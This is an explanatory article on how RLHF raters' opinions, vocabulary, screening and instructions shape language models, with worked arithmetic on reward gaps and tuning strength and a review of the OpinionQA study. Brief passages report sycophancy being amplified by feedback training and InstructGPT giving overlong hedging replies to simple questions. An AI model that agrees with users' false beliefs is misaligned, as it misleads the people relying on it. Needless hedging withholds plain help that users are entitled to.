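# Raters' Opinions and Vocabulary in Feedback-Trained Language Models

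## How raters' choices change a language model

A large language model continues text by using the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one, and repeating. Companies turn these models into chatbots with the help of raters, people paid to write answers for the model to imitate or to say which of several model answers is better. The group whose work trained a given model is its rater pool, and it can be small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

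Some researchers think that finished chatbots lean towards their raters' political and moral opinions and overuse the raters' favourite words. Judging this claim takes some knowledge of how a person's preference between two paragraphs changes a language model. The arithmetic is short, and under common settings it can turn a very slight preference into a large change in behaviour.

### The stages of training

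Training begins with text prediction. Engineers feed a network a very large amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) so that it gives more probability to the word that came next. The resulting base model can reproduce a great deal of human knowledge, but it answers a question only to the extent that answers tend to follow questions on web pages. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why text prediction is not enough. If half of all people hold some misconception, a good text predictor should be able to produce it, but nobody wants a chatbot to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

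In the next stage, the model learns to imitate raters. The raters write demonstrations, which are complete answers of the kind the developer wants, and the engineers train the model on them with the same method as before. This makes the model more likely to produce the words the raters wrote. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user types in).

In the next stage, the model produces several answers to each prompt, and raters rank them instead of writing their own. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt, and they covered about 33,000 prompts. Engineers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. Training raises the reward for answers that raters preferred and lowers it for answers they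 rejected. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the reward model replaces the raters. The chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

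Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the chatbot directly on a stored set of comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. The pairs that the current model orders most wrongly get the most weight. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF as still the dominant method and DPO as increasingly popular. The choice of method changes raters' effect on a model less than one might expect, because both methods are designed to reach the same end point.

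### Writing and choosing

Raters affect a model differently when they write demonstrations than when they compare answers. The model learns the rater's own vocabulary from demonstrations, so if many raters write "kindly" where others would write "please", it learns "kindly" directly. In a comparison, the rater picks among answers the model has already produced, which can make an existing wording more or less common but cannot introduce one that the model never uses. Similarly, a rater who writes an essay on taxation supplies the opinion, but one who compares two essays can only favour one of the views on offer.

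In practice the two routes overlap. Most of the answers that InstructGPT's raters compared came from models that had already imitated demonstrations, so a word the model learned from demonstrations could become more common still through the raters' choices. DPO can also combine the two routes. When Rafailov and colleagues have a ready-made set of comparisons but lack the model that produced the answers, they first train their model to imitate the preferred answers. The answers the raters chose then serve as demonstrations too, though their wording comes from whatever model wrote them.

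Raters' choices also pass the developer's instructions on to the model. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging replies to simple questions. They suspect this is partly because they told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about what one does not know. Raters may then have preferred hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned that preference. They did not test this explanation, but it illustrates how instructions could affect a model through raters' choices alone, even if no rater ever wrote a hedged answer.

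### From a slight preference to a large shift

Nearly all reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write P for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two answers. Then

log( P / (1 − P) ) = r(A) − r(B)

The fraction P / (1 − P) is the odds of preferring A, and the logarithm is natural. Equal rewards mean that raters split evenly, and a reward 1 higher for A means that 73% of judgments favour A. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer does not change P.

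*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers, one of which 51% of raters prefer. If a model were trained only to maximize reward, its best policy would be to give that answer every time, even though nearly half of raters prefer the other. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model, meaning the model as it was when feedback training began. That model has normally already been trained to imitate demonstrations, so it is not strictly a base model. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point to gain reward.

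This trade-off has an exact solution:

tuned probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp( reward / β )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one still has to rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this distribution is optimal by showing that reward minus penalty equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the model and this distribution. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so no model can do better. DPO rearranges the formula for this distribution to express the reward, then substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, which removes the reward model from the calculation.

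For a pair of answers, A and B, tuning multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(gap / β). Because exp(gap) equals the raters' odds, this multiplier is the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

If two answers differ in only one wording and raters prefer one of them 52% of the time, the odds in its favor are 52 to 48, or 1.083, and the reward gap is about 0.08. With β = 1, tuning multiplies the odds of the preferred wording by 1.08, which hardly anyone would notice. With β = 0.1 the multiplier is 1.083 to the tenth power, about 2.2, and with β = 0.02 it is 1.083 to the fiftieth power, about 55.

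Developers have used those small values of β. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarizing forum posts. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with 0.02. Xiao and colleagues ran their experiments at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

The figure of 55 comes from a formula for the exact optimum, which real training does not reach. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that algorithms such as PPO approximate this optimum only when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible network. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a large β in their paper means strong tuning.) Developers may also stop early on purpose, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the distortion without removing it. The formula leaves out the further training on ordinary text that the main version of InstructGPT mixed in to preserve skills the tuning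 had damaged.

The reward gap is an estimate. Telling a 52% preference from an even split, at two standard errors, takes about 2,500 comparisons that depend on the wording in question, and a reward model trained on fewer may miss the gap or get its sign wrong. Reward models also tend to overfit their comparisons. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β then partly corrects the scale of the rewards and amplifies less than the formula implies. Doubling every reward gap has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. When there is a penalty, the size of the gaps determines the size of the shift, so the claim in Elle (2025), *Reward Model Perspectives*, that any two reward models which rank answers in the same order will train a language model to the same outcome is too strong. It would be true without the penalty.

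Raters compare whole answers, which differ in length, accuracy, tone and much else. Shapira and colleagues analyze traits that an answer either has or lacks. Under gentle tuning, such a trait spreads if answers with it earn a higher average reward than answers without it. Under hard tuning, a few answers with extreme rewards can dominate and even reverse the direction of the change. A word can therefore become more common without any rater liking it, if it tends to appear in answers that raters liked for other reasons.

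### A pool that disagrees

The 52% in the example could come from a pool in which everyone is nearly indifferent or from a divided one. Suppose half the raters prefer the wording 56% of the time and the other half prefer it 48% of the time. The pool as a whole prefers it 52% of the time, so tuning makes the wording more common. Without the first half, the preference falls to 48%, the reward gap becomes −0.08, and tuning makes the wording less common. The table shows the ideal result for a wording that the starting model uses in 10% of the places where it could.

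| β | Multiplier, whole pool (52%) | Share after tuning | Multiplier, averse half only (48%) | Share after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 10.7% | 0.92 | 9.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 20% | 0.45 | 4.8% |
| 0.02 | 55 | 86% | 0.018 | 0.2% |

Even with the same starting model, prompts and algorithm, a change in raters too small to notice in a casual look at the data can make a rare wording common or almost absent. This is the main reason to take claims about rater pools seriously, but it is also a reason for caution about any particular claim, since nobody can work out from first principles whether a given pool will prefer the wording more or less than half the time.

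The averaging happens because the reward model's input contains the prompt and the answer but nothing about the person who judged them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that with unlimited data the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against all the others. This score does not reflect how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. In their example, a chatbot helps American students apply to college and learns from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though poorer students lose much more from the omission than well-off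 students gain.

If 80% of customers always prefer the answer without the grant and 20% always prefer the answer with it, the reward gap is the logarithm of 4, about 1.39. At β = 0.1, ideal tuning then divides the odds of mentioning the grant by 4^10, or roughly a million.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a real dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies. A reward model fitted to the helpfulness half scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, and one fitted to the harmlessness half did so in 3.7%. The model fitted to all the data did so in 25.1%, a compromise that matches neither set of judgments. The division here came from the raters' instructions and not from differences between the raters, but the reward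 model cannot detect either kind of division.

Xiao and colleagues add that tuning distorts even a perfectly accurate average. By their analysis, a tuned model reproduces the raters' shares only if β = 1 and the starting model was evenly split between the answers. In the first row of the table, the starting model was not evenly split, and the tuned model uses the wording 10.7% of the time although the raters split 52 to 48. A small β exaggerates majorities, so that at β = 0.1 a 70% preference becomes more than 99%. They call the extreme case, in which the minority view vanishes from the output, preference collapse. When they sampled pairs of answers from two openly available models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting probabilities mostly lay near 0 or 1, so an even split is rare. A tuned model can therefore share its raters' majority opinion and still have an opinion distribution (the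 shares of its answers that fall on each option of a question) very different from theirs.

In practice, raters often disagree with one another. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate model answers on five-point scales. They found disagreement in 85.3% of cases, though they counted any difference in rating.

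How the developer handles disagreement among raters also matters. To limit costs, Ouyang and colleagues had a single rater judge most comparisons. Over many similar pairs, if 52% of raters prefer one kind of answer, 52% of the labels will favor it. If the developer instead asks three randomly chosen raters about each pair and keeps the majority verdict, that share rises to 53%. This raises the reward gap from 0.08 to 0.12, which at β = 0.02 lifts the ideal multiplier from 55 to about 400. Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling disagreement in actual DPO training and found that keeping every rating reduced the toxicity of the model's answers about 53% more than a majority vote did.

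Some disagreement among raters is random noise, which does less harm than a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw this distinction for raters whose judgment varies with stress or fatigue. If the variation is independent across raters and centred on a stable preference, collecting more labels averages it out. If it persistently leans one way, averaging does not remove it, and it becomes part of the reward. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but does not show that tired raters bias models. The same algebra applies to any shared leaning, including one that comes from a common dialect or politics.

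Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of raters they were not trained on. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the left-out raters with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for raters in the training set, so most of what they learned was evidently common to the whole team. But everyone on the team had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so we can infer little from this result about raters someone else might have hired. Given the arithmetic above, even a small part of the reward model that is specific to its raters need not stay small.

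### What a match with the raters could mean

If tuning causes a model to share its raters' opinions or vocabulary, there are three possible explanations, because the formula fixes how probable each answer becomes but not how the network arrives at those probabilities. For example, a chatbot tuned on the choices of mostly young tenants might come to favour rent control. The simplest explanation is a direct imprint, in which answers in favour of rent control earned higher rewards and became more likely, and nothing in the model represents the raters. The second is generic approval seeking, in which the model has learned what readers in general tend to reward. Support for rent control sounds considerate, so a pool of landlords' accountants might have produced much the same chatbot. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false, is a plausible case, since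 a taste for agreement is probably common to many pools, but the account that Shapira and colleagues give of its growth needs only the reweighting of a direct imprint. The most ambitious explanation is a pool-specific rater model, in which the network represents what these particular raters believe and like, and uses this to choose answers. The chatbot would then also take a young tenant's view of parking fees or inheritance tax, even though no rater ever compared two answers on those topics. Agreement on rent control fits all three explanations, and telling them apart takes experiments that change the raters or test questions the raters never judged.

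## Finding out who the raters were and what they were told

To test whether a model has picked up opinions or vocabulary from its raters, researchers first need to know who the raters were and what the developer told them to do. Companies have published some of this information, often in the appendices of papers, but second-hand accounts sometimes get it wrong.

### OpenAI's survey of 19 raters

OpenAI found InstructGPT's raters through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data. Ouyang and colleagues sent the team of about 40 a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people answered. 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and 5% each were Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean. These percentages fit 18 respondents, so 22% is four raters and 5% is one. Of the 19, 14 were under 35 and 17 had a university degree.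 Ten identified as Southeast Asian, six as white, three as Latinx, two as Black and one as East Asian, and some gave more than one answer.

Ouyang and colleagues write that their raters mostly came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Filipinos and Americans made up only 7 of 18 raters, so this is true only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asia. The ethnicity question had no South Asian option, which probably explains why ten people chose "Southeast Asian" when only four were Filipino. The distinction matters for claims about dialect because Philippine and Bangladeshi English differ.

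No respondent was Kenyan or Nigerian, but more than half the team did not answer. If four of the 40 raters had been Nigerian and chance alone had decided who replied, the probability that none of them would be among the 18 respondents is about 8%. With two Nigerians, it is about 30%. The survey is therefore decent evidence against a large Nigerian group but does little to rule out a small one.

The survey also did not ask about politics or religion, so anyone who says that InstructGPT has its raters' politics must guess those politics from age, education and nationality. The survey's numbers also change as people repeat them. Citing another paper, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) write in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Filipinos and Bangladeshis make up 50% of all OpenAI's crowd workers. The original figure is eight people out of 18, on one project.

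### Other pools, and who did most of the work

OpenAI's own rater pools differed, and those for its earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be white and American. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues hired through Upwork and through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where they invited only workers in the United States. About 30 "select" workers received the high-priority tasks, while a larger general group mostly did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful answers.

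| | InstructGPT (19 replies) | Anthropic, general group (115 replies) | Anthropic, select group (28 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |

These percentages are shares of workers, but workers who made more judgments contributed more of the training data. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 workers produced some 80% of the data. In the company's separate red-teaming study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 50 of some 300 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Anthropic's demographic survey was anonymous, so nobody can weight the answers by how much work each person did.

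When so few people supply most of the data, one person's habits can matter. Twenty workers who produce 80% of the data average 4% each. If one of them always chose a certain wording and everyone else split evenly, the pooled data would favor that wording in 52% of comparisons. Strong tuning can greatly amplify even a preference that slight. A demographic profile would not help predict such a quirk.

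Google and Meta disclosed less about their raters. *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on a Google chatbot, reports that 25- to 34-year-olds were over-represented among the raters and that the pool might not reflect the chatbot's users. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have disclosed, found neither the number nor the demographics of the people who rated answers for Meta's Llama 2, and nothing about them in Meta's follow-up work.

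### Different jobs under one name

Papers and news reports use "annotator" or "labeler" for several jobs, and these affect a model in different ways.

InstructGPT's raters wrote prompts and demonstrations as well as ranking answers. They wrote about 11,300 of the 12,700 prompts in the demonstration training set, so they chose most of its topics. OpenAI's customers chose most of the topics in the ranking set, where they supplied four fifths of the prompts. The demonstrations for the raters' own prompts averaged only 38 tokens, so essay words like "delve" had few chances to appear.

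Anthropic's raters wrote no demonstrations, because Bai and colleagues skipped that stage. The raters' own words could still enter the data through edits. Late in the project, Upwork workers could edit one of the model's answers, and Anthropic stored the edited version as better than the original. Such a comparison can reward a word the model would never have produced. Bai and colleagues estimate that editing affected less than 10% of the data from that phase.

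Red-teamers at Anthropic chose the more harmful of two answers. Anyone using these choices to train a harmless assistant has to reverse them first. The choices are also little evidence of which answers the red-teamers would like to receive.

The Kenyan workers in a well-known *TIME* investigation had a different job, which was to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to the outsourcing firm Sama in November 2021. About three dozen workers did the labelling, in three teams. OpenAI confirmed that their labels contributed to a toxic-text detector, which it later built into ChatGPT, and to efforts to remove such text from training data. Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned.

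The workers classified passages by the kind of harm they contained, and did not choose between chatbot answers or write any. They could have changed ChatGPT's vocabulary by removing text, since a detector can block an answer or remove a document, but they had no direct way to pass on a favourite word. Perrigo adds that OpenAI does not name its outsourcing partners, so the report leaves open who did other work for ChatGPT, and it is not evidence that Kenyans compared ChatGPT's answers.

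### Instructions

What looks like raters' personal taste can come from their instructions, as may have happened with InstructGPT's hedging. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the guidelines for InstructGPT's raters and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They say that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning the preferences of the researchers and, through them, OpenAI.

Ouyang and colleagues published their guidelines for the final evaluation of the models in the most detail. Under these, raters should favour clear language and mark down long or rambling answers. In borderline cases, they should choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. They should usually put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, although during training Ouyang and colleagues had told them to put helpfulness first. Someone who mistook the evaluation guidelines for the training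 guidelines would therefore predict a more cautious model than the one the raters were asked to produce.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave their raters more freedom, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. But they also told them that lying is not helpful, that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, and that a good answer is "appropriately humble". A polite, modest chatbot is therefore weak evidence about raters' personal tastes, even at Anthropic. Raters also did not always follow the instructions, and often preferred answers with web links that did not work despite being warned that the model invents links.

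### Screening

Developers also choose raters who already agree with them. OpenAI's researchers flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers themselves, then measured how often each candidate made the same choices, with a loose cutoff of 75% on both tasks. They also graded candidates' replies to sensitive prompts, looking for a score of 6 out of 7. Finally, they asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive topics, as a substitute for hiring by demographic group, which the law did not allow.

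Meta's screening was stricter on paper. According to *Llama 2* (2023), one test had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, and candidates passed if they agreed with the team's preferences on more than 26. If the questions are treated as independent, a candidate who shares the team's judgment 90% of the time passes about four times in five, and one who shares it 73% of the time passes about one time in 20. *Decoding Alignment* says the tests may have applied only to people who wrote demonstrations. *Llama 2* says the tests selected people for its "different data collection tasks", and the ranking questions suggest that these tasks included comparisons, but the paper does not settle the matter.

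For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, the developers used both members of their own consortium and outside raters chosen through qualification tasks. Before starting, every rater went through a calibration phase, with individual reports and group discussions meant to get everyone to interpret the guidelines the same way.

A Bangladeshi rater who passed OpenAI's tests may judge answers more like OpenAI's staff than like most people in Bangladesh. This is a problem for any study that uses a national opinion survey to represent raters of that nationality.

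Still, screening leaves plenty of room for personal taste. InstructGPT's raters often disagreed with one another, and the screening tests covered sensitive content and overall quality, so they probably would not have caught a mild fondness for a particular word. OpenAI also hired some raters from the same vendors without screening them and kept their judgments out of training. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened raters did, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. Screening may therefore have changed little, but the gap in quality between the two models was so large that almost any group of raters would have noticed it, so this comparison is weak evidence about subtler tastes.

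Anthropic selected raters for how well and how inventively they wrote, not for agreement, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. Bai and colleagues later found that their researchers and raters agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, although it was trained only on the raters' judgments. This would be expected if much of the disagreement was individual noise that training averaged out.

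### What developers want raters for

Coyne sorts these arrangements by the role the developer gives to the raters' judgments. Under the extension model, raters stand in for designers who have no time to judge every case, and a designer who disagrees can overrule them. Under the evidence model, raters tell designers something the designers do not know, such as the right dose of a medicine or what a community finds offensive. Under the authority model, raters decide because they represent the public, much as a legislature does, so developers should pick them at random or as a representative sample.

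Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's 2022 assistant as evidence. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method that lets a developer choose which groups' judgments count and in what proportions.

Coyne is concerned with what purpose raters should serve, but each model also implies something about the effect raters should have on the language model if the arrangement works as intended.

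| Role of the raters | Whose views the model should end up with | Effect of replacing the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' | Small, if the new raters pass the same screening; new instructions would matter more |
| Evidence about facts | Nobody's in particular | Small, if the new raters are equally competent |
| Evidence about a community | The community's | Large, if the new raters come from a different community |
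| Authority | The raters' own, on purpose | As large as the difference between the pools |

If InstructGPT's raters had served only to extend the researchers' judgment, a resemblance to young Filipinos would be a defect in the process. Real projects use raters both to extend the researchers' judgment and as a source of evidence. Coyne points out that OpenAI's question about cultural groups treats raters as a source of evidence, and that Anthropic's chat channel, where researchers discussed hard cases with raters, diluted the raters' judgment with the researchers' own.

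Vague instructions make the mixing worse. OpenAI's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that they could not tell whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Raters who fall back on their own opinion give the model their tastes instead of the designers'. How often this happens has to be measured, and Coyne and Ouyang et al. both call for research on how much the wording of instructions changes raters' judgments.

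### Experts, users and AI models as raters

General crowdworkers like those of 2022 are no longer the obvious raters to look for, because they can judge fewer of the answers as models take on harder questions. InstructGPT's raters generally had to skip questions that required expertise they lacked. Firms such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and assess answers for AI developers. These specialists are likely to pass on professional habits as well as national ones. A lawyer's liking for "notwithstanding", for example, probably comes more from law school than from nationality.

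Users rate answers too. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that OpenAI will use the choices to train a later reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose values such training captures, reports that users in 193 countries could give feedback by January 2024 and calls this a significant improvement in diversity. But those users' influence would depend far more on how many people in each country responded, and how much weight OpenAI gave them, than on the number of countries.

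AI models now do some of the rating too. Coyne calls this a major new trend and cites early studies in which training on an AI model's rankings worked about as well as training on people's, or better, at lower cost. In one version, constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model judges which answer follows them better. The principles reflect the designers' preferences, while the judging model's interpretation of words like "harmful" comes largely from its training text. Coyne also describes a variant in which a representative outside group chooses the principles.

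This complicates a test for raters' marks, because the AI judge may itself have been trained on feedback from an earlier pool of raters. A new model could then acquire those raters' preferences even though none of them saw its answers. A chatbot from 2026 could in principle resemble a pool from 2022 more than the experts its developer hired this year. Researchers might now look for marks left by the writers of the principles, the users, the experts and the judge's own raters. For many commercial models, outsiders cannot tell how much each group contributed.

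### A profile and a prediction

A sound test therefore starts with a written profile of the rater pool for each stage of training. The profile covers who did the work, how many judgments each group supplied, what the instructions were, how the developer screened candidates and who wrote the prompts. It also lists what is missing, which for InstructGPT includes information on the 21 or so raters who did not answer the survey and on how the team divided the work.

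The next step is to make a prediction before anyone measures the model, naming a group, a trait, a direction of change and a model to compare against. A researcher who measures first can nearly always find a group that fits. InstructGPT's 18 respondents had ten nationalities. If the model had an independent 5% chance of resembling each nationality by accident, it would have a 40% chance of resembling at least one.

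The best traits to test are ones that the instructions didn't cover and on which the raters probably differ from the researchers. Vocabulary is a better candidate than politeness, which Anthropic's raters were told to reward. Opinions are harder to test in InstructGPT, because only 7.7% of the prompts in the ranking set asked for opinionated content and 1.1% for a moral judgment. That 1.1% is about 365 prompts spread over many subjects, far too few for a reward model to learn the raters' slight leaning on any one moral question. It could still have learned a strong and widely shared leaning.

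One could predict that InstructGPT will use more words typical of Philippine or Bangladeshi English, as opposed to American English, than its base model, GPT-3. This increase should be larger than the increase for words typical of Nigerian English, since no respondent was Nigerian. An equal increase for all three varieties would suggest the influence of something they have in common, such as a formal register, and a shift towards American usage would suggest the influence of the researchers and their instructions.

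## Measuring whether a model's opinions match those of its raters

Nobody has published the political opinions of InstructGPT's raters, so researchers cannot compare a model's opinions with theirs directly. Instead, they find out which groups in a national opinion poll the model resembles, then ask whether the raters are similar to those groups. Most such studies follow a method from 2023, and its details determine how much researchers can learn about raters from the results.

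### The OpinionQA method

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the OpinionQA dataset from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to driverless cars. Pew also recorded respondents' characteristics, such as age, income, religion and party, which let the researchers compute an opinion distribution for each of 60 overlapping groups of Americans. They put the questions to nine models, six from OpenAI and three from AI21 Labs.

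The prompt contains the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". Santurkar and colleagues read off the probability that the model gives each letter as its next token. They leave out the refusal option and all tokens that aren't option letters, then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If A has probability 0.3, B has 0.1 and the other letters have 0, the model's opinion distribution is 75% A and 25% B. They use the word "opinions" for brevity and do not think that models have any of their own.

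To compare a model with a group, they use the Wasserstein distance W, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a share of the answers by one option costs that share, and moving it by two options costs twice as much. For a question with N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score is

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1), averaged over all questions

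A score of 1 means the model's answers and the group's answers have identical distributions. Because the distance takes the order of the options into account, a model that answers "a fair amount" where everyone in the group answers "a great deal" scores higher than one that answers "not at all".

### Collapse to the most common answer

Suppose 40% of a group choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. If a model gives the first option 100%, matching the group means moving 30% by one step, 20% by two and 10% by three, for a total distance of 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1. The model's score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If a model gives each option 25%, matching the group means moving 15% from the fourth option to the first and 5% from the third to the second. The total distance is 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

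The model that always picks the group's most common answer scores worse than the one with no leaning. A model that always picks the second option scores 0.73, which is better than always picking the most common answer, because the second option is the group's middle answer. The last column of the table compares the same models with the group's most common answer alone, as if all its members had chosen the first option.

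| Model's distribution | Score against the group | Score against the group's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of the first option | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Certain of the second option | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 25% on each option | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Santurkar and colleagues compared both the most common answers and the full spread of answers because one of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a rate that no large group of Americans matches, including Democrats. On contentious topics, its answers came close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates, so a comparison of only the most common answers would have made it look like a typical Democrat. It matched the actual spread of answers in those groups much less well.

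Strong tuning exaggerates majorities, so it would be expected to produce roughly this result. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because OpenAI has not published the training data or settings for text-davinci-003. If it is right, a group's majority could have shaped the model even when the model's opinions score as a poor match for the group's.

### What the 2023 study found

The nine models are now of historical interest. Four were base models, and the other five had some tuning on demonstrations or feedback. The table gives scores for a base model and a tuned model from each company.

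| Group | OpenAI base (davinci) | OpenAI tuned (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base (j1-grande) | AI21 tuned (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
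| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | 0.827 | 0.812 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | 0.788 | 0.789 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 | 0.815 | 0.808 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.791 | 0.779 |

The base models were closest to people with low incomes and to moderates, and AI21's were closer to conservatives than to liberals. OpenAI's tuned model, text-davinci-003, was closest to liberals, the wealthy and the highly educated. It had a lower score than davinci for every group in the table, which means it was further from all of them, though people often describe the change as a move towards liberals. Among the ideological groups, its score fell least for liberals, by 0.05, and most for the very conservative, by 0.11.

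The differences between groups are also modest. The model text-davinci-003 scored 0.718 for Democrats and 0.679 for Republicans. On a four-option question, that 0.04 gap is equivalent to moving about 12% of the answers by one option.

Tuning hardly changed AI21's model. Its opinions were still closest to those of moderates among ideological groups, and to those of people who had not finished high school among educational groups. The one difference was that it no longer matched the very conservative slightly better than the very liberal. AI21 did not use OpenAI's raters or data for tuning, so this is weak evidence that the shift in OpenAI's models depends on their particular tuning rather than on tuning in general.

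Even the OpenAI models leaned different ways on different topics. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on religion, although only 12 of the questions were about it. Santurkar and colleagues also found that the group text-davinci-003 matched best overall was its best match on 57.5% of individual topics. For davinci, the figure was 56.2%.

OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, code-davinci-002, and then improved text-davinci-002 to make text-davinci-003. The models in the first two columns of the table therefore differ by more than tuning, and the study had no base model that matched text-davinci-003 exactly.

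### Comparing the results with InstructGPT's raters

Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models resemble the raters in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young, educated, and white or Southeast Asian. In a footnote to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, they caution that this does not show that the method can identify a model's raters, because OpenAI has not disclosed who rated its commercial models or what data it used. Summaries of the result tend to omit this caution. For example, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, describe it as closer agreement with the demographics of the annotating group.

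The scores support only part of the comparison. Support is strongest for education, since nearly all of the raters who answered OpenAI's survey had a degree, and text-davinci-003 matched postgraduates better than any other educational group. Among racial groups, it best matched Asian Americans, at 0.707 against 0.698 for white Americans, though a gap that small means little.

The base model matched the opinions of 18- to 29-year-olds better than those of people over 65 by 0.025, and for text-davinci-003 the gap was 0.002. Youth was one of the raters' most obvious traits, so the gap should have widened if tuning had pulled the model towards their views.

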